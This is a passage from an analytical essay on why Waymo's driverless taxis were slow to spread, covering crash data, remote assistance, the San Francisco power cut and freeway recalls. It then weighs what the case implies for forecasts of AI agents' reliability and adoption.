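The largest gap in the evidence is failures that are not crashes, which federal crash data rarely include. An article from The Verge, copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev, describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance in Austin and a recall over the cars' behavior around school buses. Waymo's comparison also leaves out collisions between two other vehicles when nothing touches the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and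 fell more than 15 feet. Police records also leave out untouched human-driven cars, so the rule is consistent. But if stopping leads other people to take risks, the rule favors a car that stops when it is unsure.

Jang's data show that the cars do tend to be stationary. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stopped at impact in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven ones. A stationary car rarely hurts anyone, so it does well in crash statistics even when it is holding up an ambulance. There is no agreed rate for how often automated cars block roads or miss school-bus signals, and no human benchmark for comparison.

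### Why the figures do not cover other places

A company's crash rate covers only the miles it chose to drive. Suppose a car crashes 80% less often than human drivers on nine tenths of the country's miles and ten times as often on the rest, perhaps because of snow or unmarked roads. If it drove everywhere, it would crash about 18% more often than people do. If the company kept it off the difficult tenth, the published record would show an 80% reduction and no sign of the problem.

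Waymo's results have carried over between cities to some extent. Its rate of injury crashes varies only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, although the human benchmarks vary more than threefold. A system that had only memorized Phoenix would not perform this consistently elsewhere. But Waymo chose these cities, mapped them first and opened each when it judged the cars ready, so the results are weak evidence of how the cars would perform in cities it has not entered. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, limited his praise to driving "on a limited scale".

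One company's safety record doesn't show how safe another's cars are either. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared the crash rates of Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco. Waymo's rate, over about a million miles, was below that of human ride-hailing drivers, while Cruise's, over about three quarters of a million miles, was well above it.

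## Why wide deployment took so long

Waymo's cars were driving around a Phoenix suburb with nobody in the driver's seat in the autumn of 2017, but the company took almost seven more years to open its service to everyone in San Francisco. People have attributed the delay to unready software, the cost of support staff, a shortage of money, regulators, and the reaction to accidents. Each contributed, and comparing places and companies that faced different obstacles helps show how much.

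### Ready for Phoenix before San Francisco

In April 2018, California began accepting applications to test cars without a driver, and that October it gave Waymo a permit for the suburbs around its headquarters. Waymo first carried people through San Francisco without a safety driver in March 2022, four and a half years after its first such rides in Chandler. The state was willing to consider an application for most of that time, but Waymo did not yet trust its car on steep streets full of cyclists and double-parked trucks, where a situation that is rare in Chandler can come up every day.

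Cruise took the drivers out of some cars in San Francisco in late 2020, more than a year before Waymo, and went on to have a much worse crash rate. Waymo therefore took longer partly because it had a stricter standard for when a car was ready.

Preparing each new city takes time too, because Waymo maps the streets and tests there before it admits riders. That work can't have been the main obstacle, since Waymo still does it and opened eight areas to the general public in 2026. Weather has probably mattered more. Of the 15 areas Waymo serves, only Denver gets regular snow, and it still has a waiting list.

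When its cars handle a condition badly, Waymo can remove that condition from their operational design domain. It did this with flooded roads earlier in 2026, and Rivers (2026) notes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that it has now done the same with freeways. This lets Waymo run a service long before its cars can handle every condition, but the company still has to solve the excluded conditions before the service can spread.

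### Freeways came last

Volvo, Toyota and Musk all expected cars to drive themselves on highways first, because highways have no pedestrians or cross traffic. Robotaxis started on city streets instead, and Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, five years after it opened its service in Phoenix. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation can usually stop, which is a nuisance on a 25-mile-per-hour street but can kill people on a freeway.

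Freeway service has since failed twice. Waymo suspended it in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company described more than a dozen such entries in a recall filed in June. Freeway rides began returning at the end of July, but cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo updated its software on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes, and a few days later three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. The recall papers date this to November 9, three days after the update, but Potter dates the entry of three cars into a closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, to November 5, which would be before the update.

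California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) quotes the department calling the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department also cited a car that seemed to try to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, though the order covered only California.

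On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no fix yet, so the cars are staying off freeways. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for it before filing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then hidden from view.

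The first suspension of freeway service gives a rough idea of how much one missing ability reduces ridership. Hubbard found that Waymo's rides in California fell from a peak of 330,400 a week in April to about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, then rose 24% in September once freeway service had mostly returned. Summer demand and a growing fleet complicate the comparison, but losing freeways probably reduced Waymo's rides by between 5% and 20%.

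### How remote assistance works

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks with cones in an odd pattern. The car sends a remote worker a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. Before answering, the worker looks at live video from the car, which they can rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what its sensors detect. In harder cases the worker can tell the car to use a certain lane or draw a path for it. The car's software checks the suggestion against what the sensors detect and can reject it.

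In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating remote assistance for driverless cars, Waymo said its staff answer a car's request in seconds and the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. The system passes each request to someone in a pool of staff who is certified for that kind of task, and the staff do not watch particular cars. Waymo also has a tool that lets them move a stopped car off a fast road at two miles per hour, but it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla's staff have more control and, as a last resort, can take over a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the letters Markey's office published.

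The software does not always catch a bad suggestion from a remote worker. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car wrong information. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their remote staff help the cars.

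In 2023, after a *New York Times* report, Cruise's chief executive Kyle Vogt disclosed that its cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Gizmodo (2023) reported that in many cases this meant once every four to five miles. The Truth About Cars' *Shocker* adds that Cruise employed one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, and the company's letter to Markey says roughly half of its remote workers are in the Philippines. Hubbard counted 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter at which remote staff helped a car.

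| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per remote worker on duty | 15 to 20 | about 43 |
| Frequency of help | A session every four to five miles | A stop with remote help about every 205 miles in California |
| All operations staff per car | about 1.5 | – |

The rates for Cruise and Waymo differ 45-fold in the second row, but they measure different things. Cruise counted every session, while California counts only stops, and a car can request help without stopping. At California's rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, the four million miles Waymo drove each week in February would have produced about 20,000 stops a week, or fewer than two an hour for each worker on duty. Either most requests never appear in the state's count, or Waymo keeps many people in reserve.

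Brooks predicts that the rate of human intervention will determine whether robotaxis make money. That now looks doubtful for remote assistance alone. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. At an assumed $30 an hour, that would cost about $350,000, or less than $1 for each of the 400,000 weekly rides Waymo was giving. The other staff, including those who clean, charge, repair and retrieve the cars, cost more.

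*DSHR's Blog* (2023) estimated Cruise's costs using the *Times* report of 1.5 workers per car. At $18 an hour, the staff and equipment for one car cost $306 a day, more than twice the $144 for a human driver working eight hours. On those figures, adding cars would have increased Cruise's losses. The company was planning very rapid expansion at the time, so its managers must have expected the ratio of staff to cars to fall quickly.

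Cars need less help over time as their software improves. Motional, a robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because its cars have got better at changing lanes around them. These figures are shares of all interactions, and the company did not say how far the total had fallen. Hubbard found that Waymo's rate of stops per mile in California stayed flat from the second quarter of 2026 to the third.

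### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and that day the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waymo had added this check as a precaution when it had few cars, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The check had worked during smaller outages.

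In a filing to state regulators, Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. If half of that day's roughly 7,000 crossings of dark signals fell within three evening hours, and each led to a request for help that took a worker two minutes, answering the requests would have required 39 people. That is more than half of all the remote staff Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. The load was probably smaller, since the cars requested help only some of the time. But some of the staff were not certified for the task, and the same pool also served every other city. Cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law school research center, staff may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult when the system treats each car as a separate problem.

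The failure also affected emergency services. A 911 dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's first-responder hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called the hotline 31 times. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, described three events in which driverless cars affected the fire department's response. Waymo declined to tell regulators how many cars had stalled and called the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

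Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that the stalling of Waymo's robotaxis during San Francisco's December power outage was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. Brooks blames engineering, comparing the cars' requests for confirmation at dark signals to a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before deploying at scale. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo told the city it can now send instructions to the whole fleet in a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals need not ask. This supports Brooks's view, because if the cars could cross safely without asking, most of the requests had been unnecessary.

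A procedure that was harmless with a hundred cars in a city failed with more than 800, and testing with a small fleet would not have revealed the problem. This is a reason to add cars gradually even after the driving software is good enough. Some emergencies also require a person at the scene. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of an ambulance's way, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). In San Francisco, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) recorded that city officials and Waymo agreed the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars.

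### Money

The cars are expensive, but their cost per ride depends mostly on how many rides each one gives, and early costs were high mainly because the service was tiny. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2021 that a Jaguar with its sensors and computers cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which implies well over $100,000. A car that costs $150,000 and lasts five years costs $82 a day. At the 24 rides a day that Waymo's cars now average in California, that is about $3.40 a ride. In Phoenix in early 2020, a few hundred cars gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, or about one ride a day each, so the same car would have cost around $80 a ride.

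Driving without passengers adds to costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove about 8.2 miles for each ride, but the average passenger trip was only 4.25 miles. Each city also needs depots for charging, cleaning and repairs before it brings in any fares, and Houston's depots serve only about 50 cars.

Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of a group of smaller businesses, which lost roughly $4 billion to $6 billion a year from 2019 to 2024. Waymo was probably responsible for much of that. Few companies could sustain such losses for so long. After 2021, as interest rates rose and investors became warier of unprofitable technology, most of Waymo's rivals lost their backers. Waymo raised $2.5 billion from investors in June 2021 and no more outside money until October 2024, when it raised $5.6 billion.

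A lack of money does not explain why nobody had a large driverless service by 2020. Carmakers and investors spent billions on driverless cars between 2016 and 2021, and the result was one small public service. Between the two funding rounds, Waymo grew from a service in the Phoenix suburbs to 100,000 rides a week. General Motors and Apple both paid for driverless car programs for years, and neither has a service today. Funding determined which programs survived long enough to benefit from better software, and it limits how quickly Waymo can now add cars.

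### Permissive states and strict ones

Regulation was probably not the main obstacle, since Phoenix and the big Texan cities did not have large driverless services by about 2019 despite permissive state rules. Arizona's governor invited companies to test self-driving cars in 2015, and the state never required the series of permits that California did. Texas passed a law in 2017 that let driverless cars use its roads without a special permit and barred cities from adding their own rules.

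States with looser rules did not get wide driverless service sooner. Phoenix had only a small service until 2023, and Texas had no driverless taxi service open to everyone until Waymo's in Austin in March 2025, almost eight years after the state passed its law on driverless cars. California, which had the strictest process of the three states, had about 57% of Waymo's cars in September 2026. Waymo also took eight months less in San Francisco than in Phoenix to go from its first cars without a driver to a service open to anyone. Waymo had learned from Phoenix by then, so the comparison is not entirely fair to Arizona, but if California's rules had severely slowed deployment, the effect would still have been visible.

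California's rules did delay companies somewhat. A company needs approval from the DMV for its cars and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Cruise (2022), a letter to the commission dated December 16, sets out the steps. In 2018 the commission allowed pilot programs, and in November 2020 it created programs that let companies charge fares. Cruise entered the pilot with safety drivers in February 2020 and the driverless pilot in June 2021. Its letter asked for a wider driverless service, and the commission approved paid rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, after eight months of argument with the city.

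Later approvals took less time. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0002 (Tier 2)* (2024) shows that the DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo on January 11, 2024, and that the company applied to the commission eight days later. The commission approved the application in early March, but Waymo didn't open Los Angeles to everyone until November, so getting the permit took less time than the rollout that followed.

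Rules matter most where they still bar driverless taxis. In August 2025, New York City allowed Waymo to test its cars only with a person at the wheel. Washington's law required a human operator when Waymo announced plans to launch there in 2026, and Waymo does not serve the city now. New Yorkers take about 20 million ride-hailing trips a month, roughly a twelfth of the national total. But even if New York allowed driverless taxis, Waymo would have no more cars than it has now.

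In China, Baidu built its service under a different legal system from Waymo's and with local governments eager to attract the industry. It passed 250,000 rides a week in October 2025, six months after Waymo reported the same number. The two services grew large at nearly the same time under very different rules, which suggests a shared cause, such as the state of the technology.

### Accidents, trust and the pandemic

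In December 2016 Uber moved its test cars from San Francisco to Arizona because it had refused to get a California permit. On March 18, 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and Uber stopped testing everywhere for about nine months.

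The death interrupted the rest of the industry only briefly. Waymo kept testing a few miles away and opened its taxi service in the same metropolitan area that December.

In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and what happened afterwards made the accident more damaging. Fortune (2024) reports that the car had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Remote staff in Arizona received a three-second video after the car had started to pull over, and an internal investigation could not establish what they saw. The staff were therefore no safeguard in an emergency that lasted seconds. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal safety officials a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

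Cruise never recovered, but Waymo's weekly rides grew fivefold in the year to May 2024, with much of that growth in the same city and under the same regulators. Accidents have ended or crippled individual programs, especially when companies were already in trouble or hid facts, but they have done much less damage to the field as a whole. California's 2026 freeway ban was similarly limited. It left Waymo's city service alone, and the state named the evidence it wanted before lifting the ban. The consequences could still grow. Federal regulators are examining whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, and are investigating a January 2026 collision with a child in Santa Monica.

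Fear of accidents may have slowed companies more than actual accidents did, since each had seen what happened to Uber. Outsiders can't measure this effect, because a company that delays out of caution looks the same as one whose software isn't ready.

The pandemic closed Waymo's Phoenix service from March to October 2020 and interrupted testing in California. It delayed deployment in Phoenix by about seven months, or perhaps a year if weak demand for shared cars discouraged investment afterwards. Google's 2017 target and Cruise's planned 2019 launch had already passed, so the pandemic can't explain why the companies missed them.

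### Why growth quickened after 2023

Waymo's growth sped up less after May 2023 than it appears from its ride totals. If driverless rides went from 100 or 200 a week in early 2020 to 10,000 a week in May 2023, they were already growing three- to fourfold a year. They then grew fivefold a year for two years. Much of the apparent takeoff was a continuation of earlier rapid growth, which was hard to notice because there were so few rides.

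Better software is the best explanation for the rest, though the evidence is indirect. Early systems used learned models mainly to recognize objects and followed largely hand-written rules for what to do next. Engineers had to add or adjust rules for each new situation, and the rules could interfere with one another. A model that learns how other road users move and how a good driver responds can apply what it learned in one city to the next. Waymo has opened new cities faster and had similar injury rates in all of them, which is consistent with this explanation.

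Learning to drive from data was not enough by itself. Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a neural network in early 2024 and had far more driving data than Waymo, yet its first taxis without safety monitors came in 2026, years after Waymo's. Waymo also used detailed maps and laser sensors and drove only in a limited area, and any of these may have given it the safety margin it needed to remove the driver.

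Cheaper sensors explain little of the growth so far. Waymo said in 2017 that building its own laser sensors had cut their cost by about 90%, from around $75,000 each, but its service stayed small for six more years. Its new vehicle, the Ojai, has a cheaper set of sensors and may matter a great deal, but ChinaTechNews (2026) reports that Waymo had only about 300 Ojais in August 2026, when its fleet was close to 4,000. Nearly all the growth came from the older Jaguars.

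New capital also came late. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, when it was already giving 100,000 rides a week and had evidence that the service worked. That money paid for its expansion in 2025 and 2026.

San Francisco's timeline gives a rough idea of how much of the delay each cause can explain. California began accepting applications for driverless tests in April 2018, and anyone could hail a Waymo in San Francisco by June 2024, 74 months later.

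| Period | Months | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 to March 2022 | 47 | A car that Waymo trusted there without a driver |
| March 2022 to August 2023 | 17 | Permission for paid rides across the city at any hour |
| August 2023 to June 2024 | 10 | Waymo's decision to admit everyone |

Regulation accounts for at most 17 months, or 23% of the total, and probably less, because Waymo was also improving its cars and enlarging its service area while it waited. The pandemic accounts for perhaps seven of the first 47 months. That leaves about 40 months, more than half of the total, in which the obstacle was the software or Waymo's confidence in it. This calculation covers only one company in one city. Money would have been a bigger obstacle for a poorer company, and the law would still be an obstacle for a company trying to open in New York.

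The main obstacle is now a shortage of cars. Waymo has about 4,500, too few to reach its target of a million rides a week.

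## What the case implies for forecasts of AI

In May 2019, when most carmakers' deadlines were still a year or two away, Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* used driverless cars to argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities. Others have since made broader arguments from the same case. They disagree about which feature of driving made driverless cars slow to arrive, and so about which forecasts of AI the case should change.

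### Driving as a minimum

Brooks reasoned that an AGI could drive, because almost any adult can, but that a self-driving car need not be an AGI. He concluded that cars able to drive anywhere must arrive before AGI or at the same time. He relied for their date on Chris Urmson, who by then ran the driverless-car developer Aurora and expected such cars to spread over "the next 30 to 50 years". On that basis, AGI could not arrive before about 2049. Brooks had been giving audiences a date of 2300 for AGI.

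The reasoning is valid, but Urmson's date was for small deployments. A reader who commented on the post quoted other interviews, in which Urmson expected these within five years and then a gradual changeover lasting 30 to 50 years. Brooks answered that Urmson meant Level 5, but the fuller quotations support the reader. Americans own about 280 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so replacing them all would take more than 17 years even if every new car drove itself from tomorrow. Replacement would take just as long if an AGI could drive perfectly. Urmson was right about small deployments, since Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020, but he also expected tens of thousands of cars within five years. Waymo had about 700 in August 2024.

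No car can yet drive wherever a person can, so Brooks's minimum still holds for an AGI with physical skills. Many AGI forecasts leave those skills out. In a 2025 interview with Karpathy, Patel set physical work aside and asked about a system that could do all knowledge work. Such a system could exist without being able to drive.

Brooks called driving a very low minimum. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) that "Compared to AGI, self-driving AI is child's play," noting that insects steer around obstacles and that scientists have taught rats and goldfish to drive. Christiano thinks driving could be as hard as being a scientist, because evolution made humans excellent at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving seems simpler to people than it is. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. Events in 2026 favor Christiano. Models reached 94% on the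 FrontierMath mathematics benchmark by September, and in November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after they repeatedly drove into closed lanes. Machines do not acquire abilities in the order in which people find them easy, so a machine's failure at something people find easy is weak evidence that it is far from doing what they find hard.

Driving also casts doubt on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own figures for computing power. They estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and they think early AGI will probably need computing power within a factor of 10,000 of that. If driving uses 1% of a brain, a car would need 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations a second. Driverless cars run on roughly 10¹⁴, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times less. When a critic raised this online, Sanders called it an excellent argument but replied that 10¹⁴ was at the bottom of their range and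 that the cars performed badly in unfamiliar places. Waymo has since gone from two metropolitan areas to 15, which weakens the second point.

### Slow lessons and early demonstrations

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for a contest in which Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, asked how likely AGI was by 2043. The contest defined AGI as a system that could do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost. They divided the route to AGI into ten steps, estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%.

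The driving case bears mainly on two of the paper's steps: inventing the right algorithms (60% likely) and finding ways for machines to learn faster than people (40%). If both were certain, the total probability would still be only 1.7%, because most of the pessimism comes from other steps, especially the 16% chance that computing becomes cheap enough. A reader could therefore reject everything the paper says about cars and still accept most of its conclusion.

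Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 forecasts of self-driving cars, going back to 1940, and grade 27 as overoptimistic and four as undecided. Musk made eight of the 31. The forecasts graded as overoptimistic include those of Justin Rattner of Intel and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose dates were right if the two men meant a first public service. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that pilot taxi services might make some of the forecasts true.

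The most useful forecasts come from people who weren't selling cars. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and a Nobel laureate in economics, expected self-driving by 1985. A quarter of the AI experts in a 1973 survey expected it by 1993. In 2016 the committee behind Stanford University's long-running study of AI expected it by 2020. Academics were therefore too optimistic about self-driving decades before carmakers made their promises in the 2010s.

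Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute the slowness partly to the difficulty of practice. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, played 44 million games in nine hours. A car gains experience only as fast as traffic moves, and its mistakes can kill people.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same comparison in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, where they collected better data, which improved the cars again. Safety limited how far companies could expand each round, so the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to go through similar cycles in other work. In their view, these cycles will often happen separately in each organization, because much of what employees know is unwritten and companies will not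 share private data.

Both papers identify a real cause of delay, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders went too far in 2023 when they treated the industry's retreat as conclusive. They cited an 81% fall in the value of driverless-car start-ups over two years and a valuation of only $30 billion for Waymo. Waymo's backers have since valued it at $126 billion. Allyn-Feuer also counts as a success a 2016 forecast that Level 4 cars would not be commercialized by 2021, although Waymo opened its taxi service to the public in October 2020.

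Karpathy measures the work between a demonstration and a product in nines of reliability. He thinks software the public depends on has the same problem as driving, because one mistake can expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, notes that by "agent" Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern whom a company would hire. Karpathy's estimate of a decade is for a system that can do a job unsupervised, which is a higher standard than finishing assigned tasks.

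The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (January 2025) that AI felt a lot like self-driving in 2018, when Waymo agreed to buy up to 62,000 minivans. Lee himself had believed in 2017 that driverless cars were about to become a large business. Shared confidence misled informed people then and could do so again. But Waymo had no public taxi service when it ordered the minivans, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026.

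A more sweeping argument in online debates is that if AGI were a few years away, driving should already be solved, because it is a narrow task on which companies have spent billions of dollars. Late in 2025, people who argued this way pointed to Tesla, which had more driving data than anyone and still had an employee in every taxi. Tesla began removing those employees in January 2026. The argument is still partly right, since owners must supervise their own Teslas, but the people making it treated a delay as a permanent failure.

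### Mistakes that someone can catch

Christiano's main reply is that few jobs depend on never failing as much as driving does. Most minutes of driving are easy, and a driver's value lies in not making a mistake in the rare dangerous ones. Software engineers, by contrast, can write tests and reread their work before anyone uses it.

Measurements of AI agents can be used to check this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of task they can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would take. By April 2026 the best model could finish three-hour tasks 80% of the time. The table uses two methods to estimate task lengths at other success rates. The first assumes that a task is a chain of steps, any of which can fail, so that the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the length the model finishes half the time. The second uses the curve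 in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), in which the odds of failure rise about 1.8-fold each time the task doubles in length.

| Chance of success required | Longest task, if steps simply chain | Longest task, on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 hours | 15 hours |
| 80% (measured) | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 48 seconds | 18 seconds |

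These are extrapolations, and the bottom rows could be badly wrong. According to METR (2026), nobody can yet replace them with measurements, because testing for a 99% success rate would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% task length would be zero. Kalra and Paddock found the same difficulty with test miles, since it takes a very large amount of testing to measure how often rare failures happen.

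On the simpler model, the agent works for about 13 hours between failures. Waymo's test cars in 2018 went about 440 hours between disengagements, assuming a speed of 25 miles per hour, and Waymo did not yet trust them to drive alone in San Francisco. Companies use agents heavily despite their lower reliability. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's new code the month before. That supports Christiano's reply for ordinary software.

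The reply stops working when a hidden fault would do too much damage. Suppose an agent attempts a three-hour task with an 80% chance of success, and an engineer spends 20 minutes checking the result and redoes it if it is wrong. The engineer spends 56 minutes on average instead of 180, saving 124. Now suppose the check misses one faulty result in 20. One task in 100 then goes out with a hidden fault, and the time saved on those 100 tasks is about 200 hours. The saving disappears if the fault does more damage than 200 hours of work is worth. A broken button on a shop's website does much less damage than that, and a leak of customer records does much more. Christiano is therefore right about software whose faults do little damage, and Karpathy is right about software that could leak customer records or do similar harm.

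Patel adds that an agent would make rare mistakes sooner than a person because it works faster. A fault that a human engineer would cause once in several years might turn up within weeks if thousands of copies are writing code. More copies can also write more tests, but those tests will catch the fault only if somebody thinks to test for it.

The same coding forecasts show that both forecasters and their critics can be wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in early 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within about six months. It took up to 18 months at Anthropic, and nobody has shown that it has happened across the industry. Critics who compared his forecast to Musk's saw almost no chance that AI would write 90% of code in 2026, but at one large company it did so within the year.

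Agents do much worse on whole projects, which a test suite can seldom fully check. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an eight-hour result refers to work a newcomer could do in eight hours, without a long-standing employee's knowledge of the business. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic reported 41% for its Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, up from 2.5% for the best agent about a year earlier. A contractor who failed on 59% of projects would soon lose their clients, so these agents are still at an early stage by Karpathy's standard, but they have improved far faster than any driverless car.

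### Computers, copies and common sense

Patel offered Karpathy three other reasons why the comparison might fail. One is that a car has to react at once using a computer it carries, which limits the size of its model. The driving computer that Tesla presented in 2019 has two chips that draw about 36 watts each. Together they use about 1.3% of a small Tesla's battery in ten hours of driving. A computer that drew ten times as much power would use about 13%, and one that drew a hundred times as much would drain the battery in less than ten hours. Agents in data centers don't have this limit. But this explanation is only partial, because a company could put an expensive computer in a few test cars to show what a larger model can do, and would have good reason to publicize a great success.

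The clearest difference between driverless cars and language models is how easily they can be copied. Each additional robotaxi costs over $100,000, while another session with a language model costs little. Karpathy made the same point, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. More than a billion people now use AI, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas Waymo's only public driverless service was in the Phoenix suburbs four years after it first took the drivers out of its cars.

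Patel also suggested that developers spent much of the driverless decade teaching cars to recognize objects and have some common sense, which current models learn in their general training. Putting AI into a new occupation might then be like moving a finished robotaxi to another city. Karpathy doubted this because language models still make many mistakes on unfamiliar tasks. The freelance results suggest that he was right in 2025, but that the models are improving.

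### Two errors in one date

A forecast of wide use combines two guesses, the date when a capability appears and the delay until many people use it. If c and d are the forecaster's guesses and C and D are what happens, the total error is

(C − c) + (D − d).

An early capability can hide a long delay, or the reverse. Three forecasters of driverless cars gave enough detail to separate the parts.

| Forecast | Capability expected | Capability arrived | Spread expected | Spread so far |
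|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, January 2018 | First driverless taxi service, 2021 at the earliest | October 2020 | Ten cities at least four years later | Took five to six years |
| Waymo's Jaguar order, March 2018 | Driverless cars already running | Autumn 2017 | 20,000 cars within about five years of that | Ten years, if Waymo meets its plan for the end of 2027 |
| Musk, April 2019 | A Tesla that needs no attention, mid-2020 | January 2026, in a few taxis | A million robotaxis about six months later | A few thousand at most after 11 months |

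Brooks and Waymo were nearly right about the capability date, as were most people who forecast a first public service somewhere. Waymo's error was almost entirely in the delay, which was at least twice as long as it had planned for. Musk was wrong about both the capability date and the delay, and his five-and-a-half-year error on the capability date was enough by itself to make his forecast wrong.

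How much of the delay in deploying driverless cars counts as slow adoption depends on which capability one means. Waymo's cars could drive themselves in a quiet suburb in 2017, and the service spread slowly after that, but they could not do so in a dense city until about 2022. More than half of the delay in San Francisco came from the software or from Waymo's doubts about it, so much of what looks like slow adoption was unfinished engineering. Scoring well on a benchmark is like driving in the suburb, and completing a client's whole project is like driving in San Francisco. Forecasts of AI should therefore allow time for the engineering needed to get from one to the other.

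AI researchers may already allow for a long delay between what machines can do and their adoption. In a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do any human task by 2047, but even odds of full automation of every occupation only by 2116. Because any occupation is a set of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to explain as a forecast of ability alone. However, the gap may instead come from the wording of the question.

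Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the delay to last decades. They distinguish inventing a method from building products that use it, and both from the changes in habits, organizations and laws that let it spread. American factories did not gain much from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Counting users exaggerates AI's effect on work, much as counting the cities where Waymo operates exaggerates its share of driving.

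*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. Waymo's history partly supports this view. Its rides were growing at least threefold a year long before many people noticed, but growth slowed in 2026 because it had too few cars. Fast growth from a small base can therefore go unnoticed for years, but it can also reach a new limit before it transforms anything.

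### One technology against many forecasts

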